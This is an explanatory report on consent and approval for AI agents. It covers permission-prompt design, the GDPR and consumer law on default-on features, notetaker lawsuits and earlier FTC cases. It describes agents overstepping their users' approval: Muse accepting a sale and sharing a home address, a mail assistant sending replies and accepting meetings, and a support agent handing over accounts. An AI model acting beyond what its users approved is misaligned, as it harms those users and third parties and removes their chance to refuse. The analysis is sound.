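At ten seconds each, 62 prompts a day take about ten minutes and 17 take just under three. The larger problem is keeping the user's attention. Suppose the agent proposes one action a week that she would refuse if she thought about it, and both rules require a prompt for it. That prompt is one of 434 in the week under the stricter rule and one of 119 under the looser rule. The looser rule is better, but she still has to approve the other 118 without getting into the habit of saying yes.

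Eight of the 17 prompts come from selling the keyboard, because every reply to a buyer is visible to someone else. Six of those eight are for routine answers such as "still available". Anyone in Robb's position would be tempted to choose "Allow Always", which would be sensible for those six. If the permission had covered only routine answers, Muse would have asked him about the offer and the address, and the day's total would have fallen to 11 prompts. Usman's wasted trip would have been prevented if Robb had refused either of those two requests.

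The count depends on the assumed steps, and a company could reduce it further by grouping prompts. For example, an agent could show six email replies on one screen for a single approval, although people may then skim the last few. Salerno and colleagues also caution that repeated approvals may show only that the user is tired of being asked, not that she has a stable preference. If an agent learns to stop asking after someone has clicked "yes" ten times, it could gain permanent permission just because she was tired.

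Asking for approval also causes delays, which the count leaves out. Usman got an answer at once, while Robb was doing something else. If Muse had stopped for approval, Usman might have waited for hours and bought a keyboard from another seller. For many sales, approval isn't worth that risk, and a seller who has agreed to meet buyers in a public place might reasonably let the agent do everything. But asking before sharing Robb's home address seems well worth it, even if it loses the sale.

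### Controls for someone who does not know the agent is there

Most of the seven controls would not help Tom much on the morning after his mail program's update. He won't look for an off switch for a feature he has never heard of, and he has no reason to open its log or review its permissions. He could undo the meeting only after noticing it, which would be too late. Undo protects unaware users much better when the change is in a document they have open.

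Automatic previews and prompts still work, because they also show Tom that the agent exists. A box reading "Send this reply and accept Thursday's meeting?" shows him the new feature while he can still refuse. The box fails if an earlier "always allow" carries over to the new feature, perhaps from one that only wrote drafts. A company can avoid this by cancelling such approvals and asking again when it adds actions to an existing feature.

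Limits set by someone else can protect a user who doesn't know about the agent, provided that they are strict by default. The same requests that exposed Signal messages on an Android phone failed on an iPhone, and that did not depend on the owner understanding agents. An agent in a mail program could likewise start without permission to spend money or write to new recipients. Users who want it to do more would have to change the setting, so the effort would fall on people who already know about the agent.

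Usman's evening depended on settings on Robb's phone that he could neither see nor control. The owners of the Instagram accounts were in a similar position, but Meta could have asked them directly. If its support agent had needed approval through an account's existing email address before replacing that address, the owner would have been asked about a stranger's request, even if she had never heard of the agent.

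## Can a default setting or an update count as consent?

If Tom complained that his mail program had accepted a meeting without asking him, the company might reply that he had agreed, because he accepted its terms of service six years ago, kept using the program after the terms changed, and left the new feature on. Whether any of this counts as consent depends on what the company needed him to consent to.

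A user may have agreed to a contract term, such as one that lets the company add features. He may have consented to a use of his personal data, such as letting an AI model read his calendar. Or he may have approved a particular action, such as accepting a meeting invitation for Thursday at four. Companies often seek all three with a single click, or with no click at all, but agreeing to one does not normally mean agreeing to the others. Similarly, a homeowner who signs an estate agent's contract has agreed to pay a fee, but she has not given the agent permission to read the letters on her desk, and she expects to hear about an offer before the agent accepts it.

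### Consent to the use of personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data, and the UK has kept a similar version. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Cookie consent clarity* (2019) explains that consent under the GDPR must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and that a person has to express it through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Tom's consent would not be free if refusing meant losing his email account for no good reason. It would not be specific if one click covered several unrelated purposes, or informed if he did not know who would use the data and why. It would be ambiguous if he had done nothing to show that he agreed.

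The leading case on defaults concerned Planet49, a German company that ran promotional lotteries online. Its entry page had a pre-ticked box that allowed cookies to track entrants for advertising, and people who did not want this had to untick it. In 2019 the EU's highest court ruled that leaving the box ticked was not valid consent (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Storing cookies requires internet users' active consent*, 2019). Nobody can tell whether a person who left a box ticked agreed with the text beside it or never read it.

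A default-on feature is much like a pre-ticked box, except that many users never see the box. The court also found that pressing the button to enter the lottery was not consent to the cookies, because consent must be specific. This second finding may matter more for agents. Tom typed "answer Dana" after the update, but he did it to get a draft. That request doesn't show that he agreed to new uses of his calendar data, just as entering a lottery doesn't show that someone agreed to tracking.

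### Using data without consent

Planet49 needed consent because EU law specifically requires it for advertising cookies. For most other uses of personal data, a company can rely on one of the GDPR's five other legal bases instead. For example, it may use data when necessary to perform a contract with the person, or when it has a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not override. A mail provider does not ask for consent to process Dana's address each time Tom writes to her, because it needs the address to deliver the email.

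The provider might therefore argue that it needs no consent for the assistant either. The argument is good if Tom asked the program to send a reply, but weaker if he wanted a draft, since writing a draft doesn't require transmitting anything. If the company relies on legitimate interests instead, it has to weigh its interest in a more useful product against Tom's interests, including what he would reasonably expect. Six years of drafts count against the company here. Tom also has a right to object. Most inboxes contain some information about health, religion or politics, and processing it needs a further justification, often explicit consent.

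A company that does not rely on consent must still tell people what it is doing with their data. Under the GDPR, it has to explain its purposes and legal basis, who will receive the data, how long it will keep the data and what rights people have. If it wants to use data it already holds for a new purpose, it must tell people before it starts. An update that uses an existing address book for a new purpose can therefore require a notice even when it does not require consent.

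Article 25 of the GDPR requires a company to set up its product so that, by default, it uses only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. The rule covers how much data the company collects, how it uses the data, how long it keeps it and who can access it. It applies whichever legal basis the company has chosen, so it protects people who never open the settings menu. For example, an assistant answering Dana may need to check whether Tom is free on Thursday, but it does not need his old invoices.

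The problem with Article 25 is that the company describes the purpose. It could describe the purpose as "managing your working life", which would justify nearly all access, instead of "answering email", which justifies fairly little. A regulator could reject such a broad purpose as too vague, but only if someone brought it to the regulator's attention. Giving work to an agent does not transfer responsibility for it, as the UK's data protection regulator wrote about online advertising in ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026).

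### Changing a product that people already have

Consumer law asks less of a company than the GDPR's test for consent does. Article 19 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), usually called the Digital Content Directive, sets out when a trader may change a digital product that it supplies over time. It does not cover repairs and security updates that keep the product working as promised. For any other change, such as a new agentic feature, the trader must meet these conditions:

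- The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
- The consumer pays nothing extra.
- The trader tells the consumer about the change clearly and comprehensibly.
- If the change harms the consumer's access to the product or use of it in more than a minor way, the trader also gives reasonable advance notice in a form she can keep, such as an email. The notice must describe the change, its timing, and her right to leave or to keep the old version.

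A consumer harmed in this way can end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. She loses that right if the trader lets her keep the unmodified product at no extra cost and it still works as promised.

None of these conditions requires the consumer to agree. The Directive gives her information and sometimes a way out, but if she does nothing, the change goes ahead. This is sensible for a new font or a faster search, since no company could get millions of users to agree to every improvement. It is harder to defend when the software starts sending messages in someone's name.

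An off switch also makes a large difference under Article 19. If Tom can turn off sending and get his drafts back, the company has kept the old product available, and he has no right to leave. If he can only remove the assistant altogether, he cannot get the old product back, and his case for leaving is stronger. He would still have to show that losing the chance to read his replies before they are sent is more than a minor harm. That seems likely for anyone who uses email for work or sensitive family matters.

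The UK has no direct copy of Article 19. Its Consumer Rights Act 2015 lets traders improve paid digital content and add features, as long as the content still matches its description and meets the standards for quality and fitness. The update would break a promise on the mail program's shop page that "you approve every reply", but probably not a promise of only "help with replies". The Act also allows courts to strike down unfair terms, and its list of potentially unfair terms includes one that lets the trader change the product without a valid reason. But it gives consumers no general 30-day right to leave after a harmful update.

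EU law is stricter about money. Under the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, a trader must get the consumer's express consent to any payment on top of the main price. If the trader relied on a pre-ticked box instead, the consumer can get the money back. Traders also cannot charge for digital content or services the consumer didn't order, and silence does not count as consent. These rules would help Tom if the company started charging him £2 a month for the new assistant, but not if the assistant were free.

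### Continued use as agreement in the United States

US courts usually start from the contract. Cooley's *Google Secures Summary Judgment in Apps Class Action* (2026), an announcement by Google's lawyers, reports that a judge let Google discontinue a free product that some people had used since 2006, because the contract permitted it. The dispute is then often about which version of the contract applies, because companies rewrite their terms, email their customers, and treat anyone who keeps using the service as having agreed.

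Courts generally ask whether the user had notice of the new terms and did something that showed agreement to them. Courts treat users as knowing about terms they never read if the company put those terms where a reasonably careful person would have seen them. Lawyers call this inquiry notice. In *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, asked both questions about visitors to a website and concluded that they had not reached an agreement with the company.

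In *Jackson v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2023), the Ninth Circuit had refused to assume that a driver had notice of new terms. Drickey Jackson, who delivered parcels for Amazon, accused it of spying on drivers' private Facebook groups. Amazon wanted to send the case to private arbitration under terms it had introduced in 2019, arguing that Jackson had accepted them by continuing to make deliveries after it emailed them to drivers. But Amazon could not produce the email or show that he had received it, so the older terms still applied. The court also rejected the idea that drivers should have kept checking for changes themselves, writing that putting this duty on them "stands the law's notice requirement on its head", according to Courthouse News.

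A company that keeps a copy of its email is in a much better position. Tile, which makes small tracking devices, emailed its customers in October 2023 under the heading "Updated Terms of Service and Privacy Policy". Two women who said stalkers had used Tile's trackers against them later sued. One said the email had gone to her spam folder, and the other said she had never seen it. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that both were bound by the new arbitration terms (Goldman, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Allows TOS Amendment by Email*). One had shown her agreement by downloading the app and using it to search for her alleged stalker's tracker.

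Goldman, who writes about internet law, doubts that people who give a company their email address expect it to send contract changes there, and asks whether they now have notice of everything in their spam folders. The ruling does not bind later courts, and the judges stressed that a mass email would not be enough in every case. They also noted that Tile could have shown people a pop-up on their next visit and required them to accept it. As Goldman explains in *Amending Your TOS?*, the dating app Bumble did this, blocking users until they accepted its new terms. A man who had kept adding photos and swiping could therefore hardly deny that someone had clicked to accept.

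These cases are about arbitration clauses, so they do not show that continued use would authorise an agent to send messages. But the reasoning in the Tile case could extend to such an agent, because the court held that the email did not have to mention every revision. A company could put "the assistant may act on your behalf" in the linked terms and leave it out of the email.

Some US judges may also let the contract determine what a company can do with personal data. In a suit over the "voiceprints" of Facebook users, one judge called Meta's terms "controlling", according to Law360's *Meta 'Voiceprint' Privacy Suit Turns On Use Terms, Judge Says*. Under the GDPR, agreeing to terms would not by itself be consent to that use of personal data.

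### Suing over a default

In *Thele v. Google*, the plaintiffs directly challenged a default setting. They alleged that people once had to opt in to Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet, and that Google later turned it on by default, so people had to opt out. In July 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint without deciding whether the default was lawful. Wen, a litigation lawyer, explains that the plaintiffs had described what Gemini could read but not what it had read, so they had not shown a concrete injury. They also could not get a court order against the default, because they could remove the risk by disabling the feature. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs have since amended their complaint.

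The judge's point about disabling the feature is reasonable for these plaintiffs, who plainly knew about it. But people who don't know about a default won't turn it off or sue over it, and anyone who knows enough to sue also knows enough to turn it off. An agent that acts may be easier to challenge than one that only reads. Tom could produce the email his program sent and the appointment it accepted, although he might still struggle to put a monetary value on the harm.

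Thousands of people like Tom would find it harder to sue together. In June 2025 a judge refused to let Chrome users bring a class action over Google's data collection because they may have understood or consented to different things, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Chrome Data Privacy Suit Can’t Proceed as Class Action* (2025). When consent depends on what each user understood, users can be left to sue separately over claims too small to be worth bringing.

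### One update under each rule

Suppose Tom pays for his mail program and the company behaves fairly typically. A month before the update, it emails him a link under the heading "We've updated our terms". The new terms let the assistant take actions for users, but Tom never opens the email. The update is free, the program shows no notice, and a switch in the settings makes the assistant go back to writing drafts. The assistant then replies to Dana and accepts her meeting.

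| Rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, consent | No consent | Tom did nothing to agree, and he typed "answer Dana" to get a draft |
| GDPR, another legal basis | Possible for the reply, harder for the calendar | The company must justify each use and tell him about new purposes first |
| GDPR, data protection by default | Doubtful | The company must show that each default use of his data is necessary for a specific purpose |
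| EU Digital Content Directive | The notice probably fails, but Tom has no right to leave | The email did not describe the change, but he can switch back for free |
| UK Consumer Rights Act | Depends on how the company described the program | It may add features if the program still matches its description |
| EU rules on extra payments and unsolicited supply | No help | The company charged nothing |
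| US contract law | Tom may well be bound by the new terms | An email and continued use were enough in the Tile case |
| Approval of the action | None | Nobody asked Tom about Dana's meeting |

The same email might be enough to bind Tom to the new terms in California but might not properly inform him of the change in France. A US court following the Tile ruling would mainly consider whether he could have found the terms, while Article 19 requires the company to explain the change to him.

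A notice in the program would change several of these answers. If the program had responded to Tom's first "answer Dana" after the update with a sentence about sending and calendars, and let him choose between "Turn on" and "Keep drafts", the company could show in almost any jurisdiction that it had given notice. Choosing "Turn on" would also come much closer to consent under the GDPR. Even then, Tom would have agreed to a kind of action, which doesn't establish that he wanted to meet Dana on Thursday.

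### People who never agreed to anything

Dana has no contract with the maker of Tom's mail program, and Tom cannot consent on her behalf to what the program does with her messages. Courts are now considering this problem in lawsuits over AI meeting assistants, which can join a call, transcribe it and send out notes. Usually only one person in the meeting has an account with the assistant's maker.

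Justin Brewer had no account with Otter.ai when its Notetaker recorded a Zoom meeting he attended in February 2025. In *Brewer v. Otter.ai, Inc* (2025), he alleged that Otter recorded people without their consent and used the conversations to train its AI models. According to the complaint, if the host had no Otter account, Notetaker asked only the host for permission. If the host had connected an Otter account to the meeting software, Notetaker could join without anyone agreeing at the time. Otter could email participants a warning beforehand, but that setting was off by default.

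Otter's privacy policy asked account holders to get any necessary permission from "co-workers, friends or other third parties". ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' objection that Otter buried this duty in a document few participants see. An account holder who hasn't read the policy won't know that Otter is relying on her to ask.

Whether her agreement is enough depends partly on where people are. According to MoFo, a US law firm, federal wiretapping law generally requires the consent of only one person in a conversation, while California's requires everyone's. The plaintiffs argue that one person's consent is not enough even under federal law, because of an exception for recordings made to commit a crime or civil wrong.

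In August 2026 Judge Eumi K. Lee allowed the main wiretapping claims against Otter to go ahead, along with a claim about voice data under Illinois law, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). She dismissed the computer-hacking claims but let the plaintiffs amend their complaint. Otter had argued that it merely provided a service to the account holder. That did not end the case because, as Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains, Otter may have been an eavesdropper in its own right if it kept the conversations and used them for its own products. At this stage the judge had to decide only whether the plaintiffs' allegations were plausible, and Otter may still win, although Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) describes her as having held that Otter was an eavesdropper.

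If that reasoning holds, someone like Dana may have a stronger claim against a company that trains its models on her emails than against one that reads them only to help Tom reply. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that early rulings on AI tools that listen to conversations are split.

Participants can see some notetakers in the list of people on the call. The notetaker Granola captures sound from the user's computer, so it doesn't appear in the list. A lawsuit against Granola alleges that it advertises this as an advantage and leaves customers to turn on a notice for everyone else. Knowing about a recording may not be enough for consent. Bleicher and Landis describe a woman who phoned a Chipotle restaurant and heard that the call would be recorded. She alleges that nobody told her that an AI company, SoundHound, was receiving the call and could use it to improve its models.

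ZwillGen advises companies whose products depend on other people's consent to obtain it themselves or make the product unusable without it. Companies can also let any participant pause or remove the notetaker, as MoFo suggests. Brewer's complaint says a rival, Read.ai, does this. It would make some meetings awkward, since a junior employee may not want to remove the boss's notetaker.

### When the employer agrees

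At work, the employer accepts the software company's terms, and the employee usually has no contract with that company. Article 19 does not help her, because it protects consumers. Under the GDPR, employers normally rely on a legal basis other than consent, because European data protection authorities doubt that employees can freely refuse an employer. Employers must still tell staff how the software uses their data. Everyone may therefore have followed the law without the employee having agreed to anything.

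This arrangement depends on the employer knowing what it has accepted. Internet and Technology Law's *The Importance of Opting In*, a law firm's blog post, warns that some software companies turn on AI features without telling their customers' administrators. It recommends that the most senior administrator opt in first and that individual users then choose separately what happens with their own data. Outlook's calendar feature lets employees choose for themselves but doesn't require an administrator to opt in first.

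Managers can also be surprised by software their employer has agreed to use. Lindsay Waninger, a scientist at a US engineering firm, lost her job in a video meeting in February 2025. The AI notetaker Fireflies kept transcribing after she left the call and later sent her the transcript, which gave her evidence she would otherwise never have seen. According to Clifford Chance, it recorded one of her colleagues hoping that her replacement would be "a relatively strapping young man". She sued for sex discrimination in August 2026. The people who stayed on the call may well have known that the notetaker was running, but they can hardly have meant to send her that part of the conversation.

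### Asking once or asking every time

Critics of one-time consent argue that it doesn't work for tasks with many steps, such as the restaurant booking. Tom can't give specific and informed consent to a disclosure nobody has foreseen. The agent may also change after he agrees. Jenkins and colleagues, writing about the oversight of agents, ask when a single certification is enough and when an update or a connection to new tools calls for a fresh one. The same question applies to consent whenever an update adds an action the agent can take.

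The GDPR also requires companies to make consent as easy to withdraw as to give. This works for continuing access to a calendar, which Tom can cut off tomorrow, but he cannot withdraw the acceptance that Dana has already read. For actions of that kind, consent is useful only if he gives it beforehand.

Asking users to approve every step leads to approval fatigue. Ashley Zlatinov, who works on product policy at Anthropic, told a webinar reported by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that an agent might end up asking for approval "every 15 or 20 seconds". She compared the result to cookie banners. Anthropic sells agents and has an interest in fewer interruptions, but the comparison is apt. After Planet49, websites had to get an active click for advertising cookies, and many people now click whatever makes the banner disappear. The law can require people to show agreement through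 an action, but it has no good way to make them think first.

Zlatinov suggested that the agent always ask about high-risk matters and let users decide how much it may do elsewhere. This is probably the best compromise, and it fits the separation between kinds of consent. Tom could agree once to let the program use his calendar to write replies, agree again when an update lets it send them, and still approve each meeting before the program accepts it. Dana's interests are harder to protect this way, because a step that seems low-risk to Tom, such as giving her phone number to a restaurant, may not seem so to her.

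## How have authorities and courts treated earlier software that acted without users' knowledge?

Even if the new terms bind Tom, the company that makes his mail program may have broken consumer protection law, which covers what the company told him and how its conduct harmed him. Regulators have long applied this law to software. The best-known cases predate AI agents, but several involved software that shared files, spent money or sent emails without users knowingly authorising it.

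### Deception and unfairness

Most of these cases come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency. It enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and each term has its own legal test.

Deception has three elements, which the FTC (2016) restated from a policy it adopted in 1983:

- A statement, an omission or a practice is likely to mislead consumers.
- It would mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances.
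- It is material, meaning that it would probably affect what they do or decide.

Examples given by the FTC include misleading price claims and failures to perform promised services. A company can deceive people without intending to.

A practice can be unfair even if it misleads nobody. Here the FTC looks at the injury to consumers, which must meet three conditions:

- It is substantial. A small harm to many people can be enough, but distress alone ordinarily is not.
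- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.
- Consumers could not reasonably have avoided it.

Congress wrote this test for unfairness into law in 1994. The FTC has recounted that in the 1970s it used a looser idea of unfairness against whatever it saw as a violation of "public policy", which alarmed Congress. The agency then almost entirely avoided using its unfairness power in the 1990s.

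A banner offering Tom a "smarter reply assistant" could well be deceptive if it left out that the assistant now sends his replies. After six years of getting drafts from the assistant, a reasonable user would expect better drafts, and knowing that the assistant sends them would change what he typed. Unfairness would be harder to prove. Tom could not avoid a feature he didn't know about, but the FTC would also have to show a substantial injury, perhaps by adding up many small mishaps like his.

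### Details that were only in the licence

In 2007 the retailer Sears began showing pop-up invitations to 15% of visitors to its websites, according to MediaPost. It offered people who joined its online community $10 to install "research" software. Sears told them, according to the FTC, the software would confidentially track their "online browsing", and gave the full details only in a long licence at the end of registration.

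Besides what most people would call browsing, the software recorded online bank statements, prescription records and library borrowing histories, some of them from secure sessions on other companies' sites, according to PogoWasRight's *FTC approves final consent order in Sears tracking software case*.

In 2009, Sears settled the FTC's charge of deception without paying a fine. The FTC (2009) ordered Sears to destroy the data its tracking software had collected. If Sears offered such software again, it had to explain clearly and prominently what the software collected, on a separate screen from the licence.

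A legal commentary on Mondaq called it striking that the FTC had acted against a company that had fully disclosed what it did. The licence was accurate, but few people would have read it after seeing a short description that seemed sufficient. The FTC's approach is stricter than the one in the Tile case, where an email linking to new terms was enough to bind customers who had not read them. A US court could hold Tom to a sentence in his licence even though the FTC considered that sentence too hidden to correct a misleading banner.

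People who installed the Sears software knew that it tracked them, but not how much it tracked. The case differs from delegation because the software only collected data and did not act in anyone's name. In 2018 the FTC modified the order at Sears's request, as PogoWasRight's *FTC approves Sears Holdings Management Corporation petition to reopen and modify* reported. The new wording exempted ordinary apps that track only how people use the apps themselves.

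### Defaults that published files and contacts

FrostWire made free programs for sharing files with strangers over the internet. When someone installed its Android app, the default settings publicly shared the photos, documents and music already on the phone. Users could mark files as private afterwards, but the process was cumbersome, according to MediaPost's *FrostWire Settles With FTC Over Privacy Default Settings*.

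The FTC (2011) alleged that FrostWire's mobile app was likely to make a significant number of people share personal files "unwittingly". It called the default itself unfair, so it did not have to identify a false statement. It separately charged the company with deception for misrepresenting which downloaded files its desktop program would share.

The FTC's case against FrostWire depended on the scope of the sharing. People who install a file-sharing app presumably know that it shares files, and FrostWire might have argued that its users got what they asked for. But a user who wanted to share a few songs might not know that her holiday photographs were public too.

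FrostWire settled in October 2011 and paid nothing. The settlement banned defaults that share users' files, according to the FTC. ZwillGen's *FTC Slams Frostwire for P2P Default Sharing Settings* explains that users would have to select the files and confirm their choice after a clear disclosure before the software shared anything. The settlement also covered existing users, requiring FrostWire to give free upgrades to people with old versions. For Android, the order defined these as versions distributed before 6 May 2011 (FTC, 2011).

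Google Buzz is closer to Tom's situation because it was added to a mail program. Google launched this social network through Gmail in early 2010 and offered users two buttons, "Sweet! Check out Buzz" and "Nah, go to my inbox". The FTC alleged that Google enrolled some users in certain features even though they had clicked "Nah".

Clicking "Sweet!" could also lead Buzz to publish a list of the people a user emailed most often, which Google had not adequately disclosed, according to the allegations in Kelley Drye's *Google Buzz Settlement Includes Two Privacy Settlement Firsts for the FTC*. Such a list could reveal a journalist's source or a patient's therapist. People who later turned Buzz off were not completely removed from it.

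Google already had its users' contacts, just as Tom's mail program already had his. The FTC pointed out that since 2004 Google had told Gmail users it processed their messages and contact lists to provide the service. Google then used those lists for a different purpose, to build a public social network, and the FTC charged it with deception for breaking its privacy promises.

The FTC's Google Buzz settlement became final in October 2011. It banned further misrepresentations about privacy and required a comprehensive privacy programme, with independent audits for 20 years, according to EPIC's *FTC Finalizes Google Buzz Settlement but Fails to Adopt Any Recommended Safeguards* (2011). EPIC, whose complaint had started the case, objected that the FTC adopted none of the changes the public had suggested.

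The FTC did not fine Google over Buzz, although Google paid $8.5 million to settle a separate class action. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle charges that it had violated the FTC's Buzz order by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. According to EPIC's *In re Google Buzz*, the FTC reviewed Google's compliance again after a report that the company tracked the location of people who had opted out.

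### One password, fifteen minutes of purchases

In Apple's case, the user often did approve something. A child playing a game on a parent's iPhone would tap to buy an extra, such as virtual coins. A pop-up showed the charge, and a second box asked for the parent's password. Once the parent had typed it, the child could keep buying for 15 minutes without anyone entering it again.

Neither box mentioned this window or explained that entering the password approved the first charge, according to the FTC's complaint as summarised in Kelley Drye's *In-App Purchases*. Some parents may therefore not have known they were buying anything. Tens of thousands of people complained about charges made by children, and many reported losing hundreds or thousands of dollars, according to Winston & Strawn's *Apple Settles with FTC Over Unauthorized In-App Purchases*.

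The FTC brought a single charge of unfairness. The losses were substantial, and parents could not reasonably avoid a window they had never heard of. The third condition was harder to meet because the window had real benefits, such as sparing someone buying several songs in a row from typing her password each time.

Commissioner Joshua Wright dissented from the 3–1 decision because the billing practices affected only a "miniscule percentage" of Apple's customers, as *Apple to Pay at Least $32.5 Million in Refunds* (2014) reports. Companies could make a similar argument for many default-on features, which please most users and harm a few.

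But the majority treated substantial injury as a threshold, which was met once enough people had lost enough money, even if most customers had lost none. The majority also weighed the injury against the benefits of opening the window without explaining it, not against the benefits of the iPhone or the App Store. Explaining the window would have preserved nearly all of its convenience. If the same reasoning applied to an agentic feature, the company could not defend its failure to mention that the assistant sends email by pointing out how much time the assistant saves.

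According to the FTC, Apple's January 2014 settlement required it to refund at least $32.5 million and, by the end of March, to start obtaining express, informed consent before charging for purchases inside apps. Customers also had to be able to withdraw that consent at any time.

Apple had begun fixing the problem in March 2011 and had already agreed to refund some customers in a class action. The FTC brought its case anyway, and the FTC's majority considered Apple's intentions irrelevant, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Apple Agrees to Refund at Least $32.5 Million to Settle FTC Complaint* (2014).

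Amazon contested a similar case over its app store. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that it had unfairly billed parents for purchases they had not authorised, so a court ruling as well as a settlement supports this principle.

### One invitation, three emails

LinkedIn, the professional network, helped new members find people they already knew. Midpage's *Perkins v. LinkedIn Corp* sets out the steps for someone with a Gmail account:

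1. The member gave LinkedIn her email address.
2. A Google screen asked whether LinkedIn could have her contacts, and she chose "Allow" or "No thanks".
3. LinkedIn listed the contacts with every box already ticked and showed the total, for example "1132 Selected".
4. She chose "Add to Network" or "Skip this step".
5. If she added them, LinkedIn emailed each contact an invitation bearing her name.
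6. LinkedIn sent anyone who did not join a second email a week later, and a third a week after that.

With 1,132 contacts, one click could produce as many as 3,396 emails, 2,264 of them reminders.

Nine members sued LinkedIn on behalf of everyone affected. In June 2014, Judge Lucy Koh let part of the case, *Perkins et al v. LinkedIn Corporation*, continue. She found that members had consented to the first invitation but not to the two reminders. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Allows Lawsuit Against LinkedIn Over Use of Email Addresses* (2014), Koh thought LinkedIn might have actively misled users by promising not to "email anyone without your permission" three screens before it disclosed the first invitation.

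Koh's account of the harm applies readily to agents. She wrote that the reminders could damage members' reputations by making them look like people who spam their contacts or can't take a hint. This could happen without anyone losing money. A third invitation suggests that the sender won't take no for an answer, even if it has the same wording as the first.

*Email Harvesting* (2014), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, questioned whether the law should treat the second and third emails differently from the first. A member who invites a former colleague presumably wants him to join, and a reminder helps achieve that. An agent's provider could use the same argument to defend almost any step towards the user's goal. For example, the provider could argue that Tom wanted to answer Dana, who wanted to meet, and that accepting the meeting answered her.

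The argument is weaker when the extra steps serve the company. The same blog post described the emails as "designed solely to benefit LinkedIn". Warner Norcross' *LinkedIn lawsuit again shows personal relationships can have commercial value* quotes LinkedIn executives as saying that people needed an average of 3.2 emails before they signed up. LinkedIn therefore had a good reason to send three, whether or not its members wanted them sent.

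This commercial motive also helped the members' legal case. Koh dismissed their claims under two federal laws on access to electronic communications. The surviving claims were mainly under the right of publicity, which protects people from the unauthorised commercial use of their names, and California's unfair competition law. *LinkedIn Can’t Shake Publicity Rights Claims Based on Reminder Emails*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that those claims survived a second attempt to dismiss them.

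LinkedIn agreed in 2015 to pay $13 million to settle. It also began telling members about the reminders and agreed to let them stop the reminders by cancelling an invitation. No court decided after a trial whether LinkedIn had broken the law.

### From fixed steps to an agent's own choices

Matt Robb's keyboard sale follows the same basic pattern as the Apple and LinkedIn cases. He approved one kind of act, and the software treated his approval as permission for other kinds.

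| Case | What the user approved | What else the software did | Who chose the extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | One purchase, at most | Accepted further purchases for 15 minutes | Apple set the window, and the child chose the purchases |
| LinkedIn | One invitation to each contact | Sent up to two reminders | LinkedIn, in advance |
| Keyboard sale | Replies to Marketplace buyers | Accepted an offer and arranged a visit to his building | Muse, during the conversation |

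The Apple case suggests that an approval covers only what the approval screen explains. Meta did better than Apple in one respect, because "Allow Always" showed that Robb's permission would last, while Apple's password box did not mention the 15-minute window. But Robb's complaint was about the kinds of act he had allowed, and "always" indicated only how long the permission would last.

OpenAI's approval cards can offer to allow future "low-risk" actions, which raises a similar problem. The cards present this as a separate choice, which Apple's box did not, but a user who cannot tell which actions are low-risk probably does not give "informed" consent in the sense of Apple's settlement.

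An agent's provider could object that Apple and LinkedIn knew exactly what their software would do. Apple could have added "and for the next 15 minutes" to its password box, and LinkedIn could have mentioned two reminders. But Meta could not have told Robb in advance that Muse would invite a man named Usman to his building at 9 p.m.

The objection has some merit, but Meta did not need to predict Usman's visit. It could have told Robb that the permission let Muse accept offers and share the address in his template, or it could have made Muse ask first. A provider can limit what its agent can do even if it cannot describe the agent's actions in advance. The FTC's view that Apple's intentions were irrelevant also makes it harder for a provider to defend itself by saying that the model chose the steps.

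Evidence of agents' mistakes would be harder to collect than the evidence in Apple's case. Parents saw the charges on their bills, and tens of thousands of nearly identical complaints showed the FTC a clear pattern. An agent may make a different mistake for each user, and many of those mistakes don't appear on a bill. If people blame their own wording, as participants in the study of Copilot in Edge tended to, they may never complain. A regulator might need the provider's records to tell whether there was a pattern.

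The main claim against LinkedIn, based on the right of publicity, may also be unavailable to people like Tom. LinkedIn used its members' names to promote itself. A mail program that accepts Dana's invitation in Tom's name isn't advertising anything, so the right of publicity would probably not help him. He might have a better case if the program added a line to his emails recommending itself.

Both cases were also about compensating users. The people who received LinkedIn's reminders had to delete them, but they were not the plaintiffs. Dana and Usman would be in the same position.

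### Changing the terms afterwards

Google's settlement with the FTC over Buzz limits how the company can use information it has already collected. If Google changes a privacy promise after collecting people's information, the settlement requires it to get their consent before sharing that information with third parties in ways the old promise ruled out (Boulton, 2011, *Google Buzz Privacy Complaint Settled with FTC*).

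The FTC had taken this position as early as 2004, when it charged Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, with applying a looser privacy policy to data collected under a stricter one. In February 2024, FTC staff warned AI companies that a company may act unfairly or deceptively if it adopts looser data practices, such as using customers' data to train AI, and announces this only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms.

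This guidance would matter to Tom if his mail provider had once promised to use his contacts only for completing addresses. But staff guidance is not binding, and this guidance is about data, so it might not cover a company that changes what its software does without breaking a promise about data. The FTC could still apply the ordinary tests of deception and unfairness to such a change.

US law is more explicit about paid subscriptions. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, to settle FTC charges that it had enrolled people in Prime without their clear consent and made it hard to cancel. The FTC relied on a 2010 law that requires online sellers of automatically renewing subscriptions to disclose the terms clearly and get express, informed consent before charging. Just before the settlement, the judge ruled that Amazon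 had broken this law by collecting billing details before disclosing Prime's terms.

Amazon must also give shoppers a clear button for declining Prime. Prime now includes Alexa+, so someone who joins for the deliveries also gets an agent. The settlement protects her decision to pay for Prime but does not require Amazon to ask separately whether she wants the agent.

### Copilot and the cheaper plan

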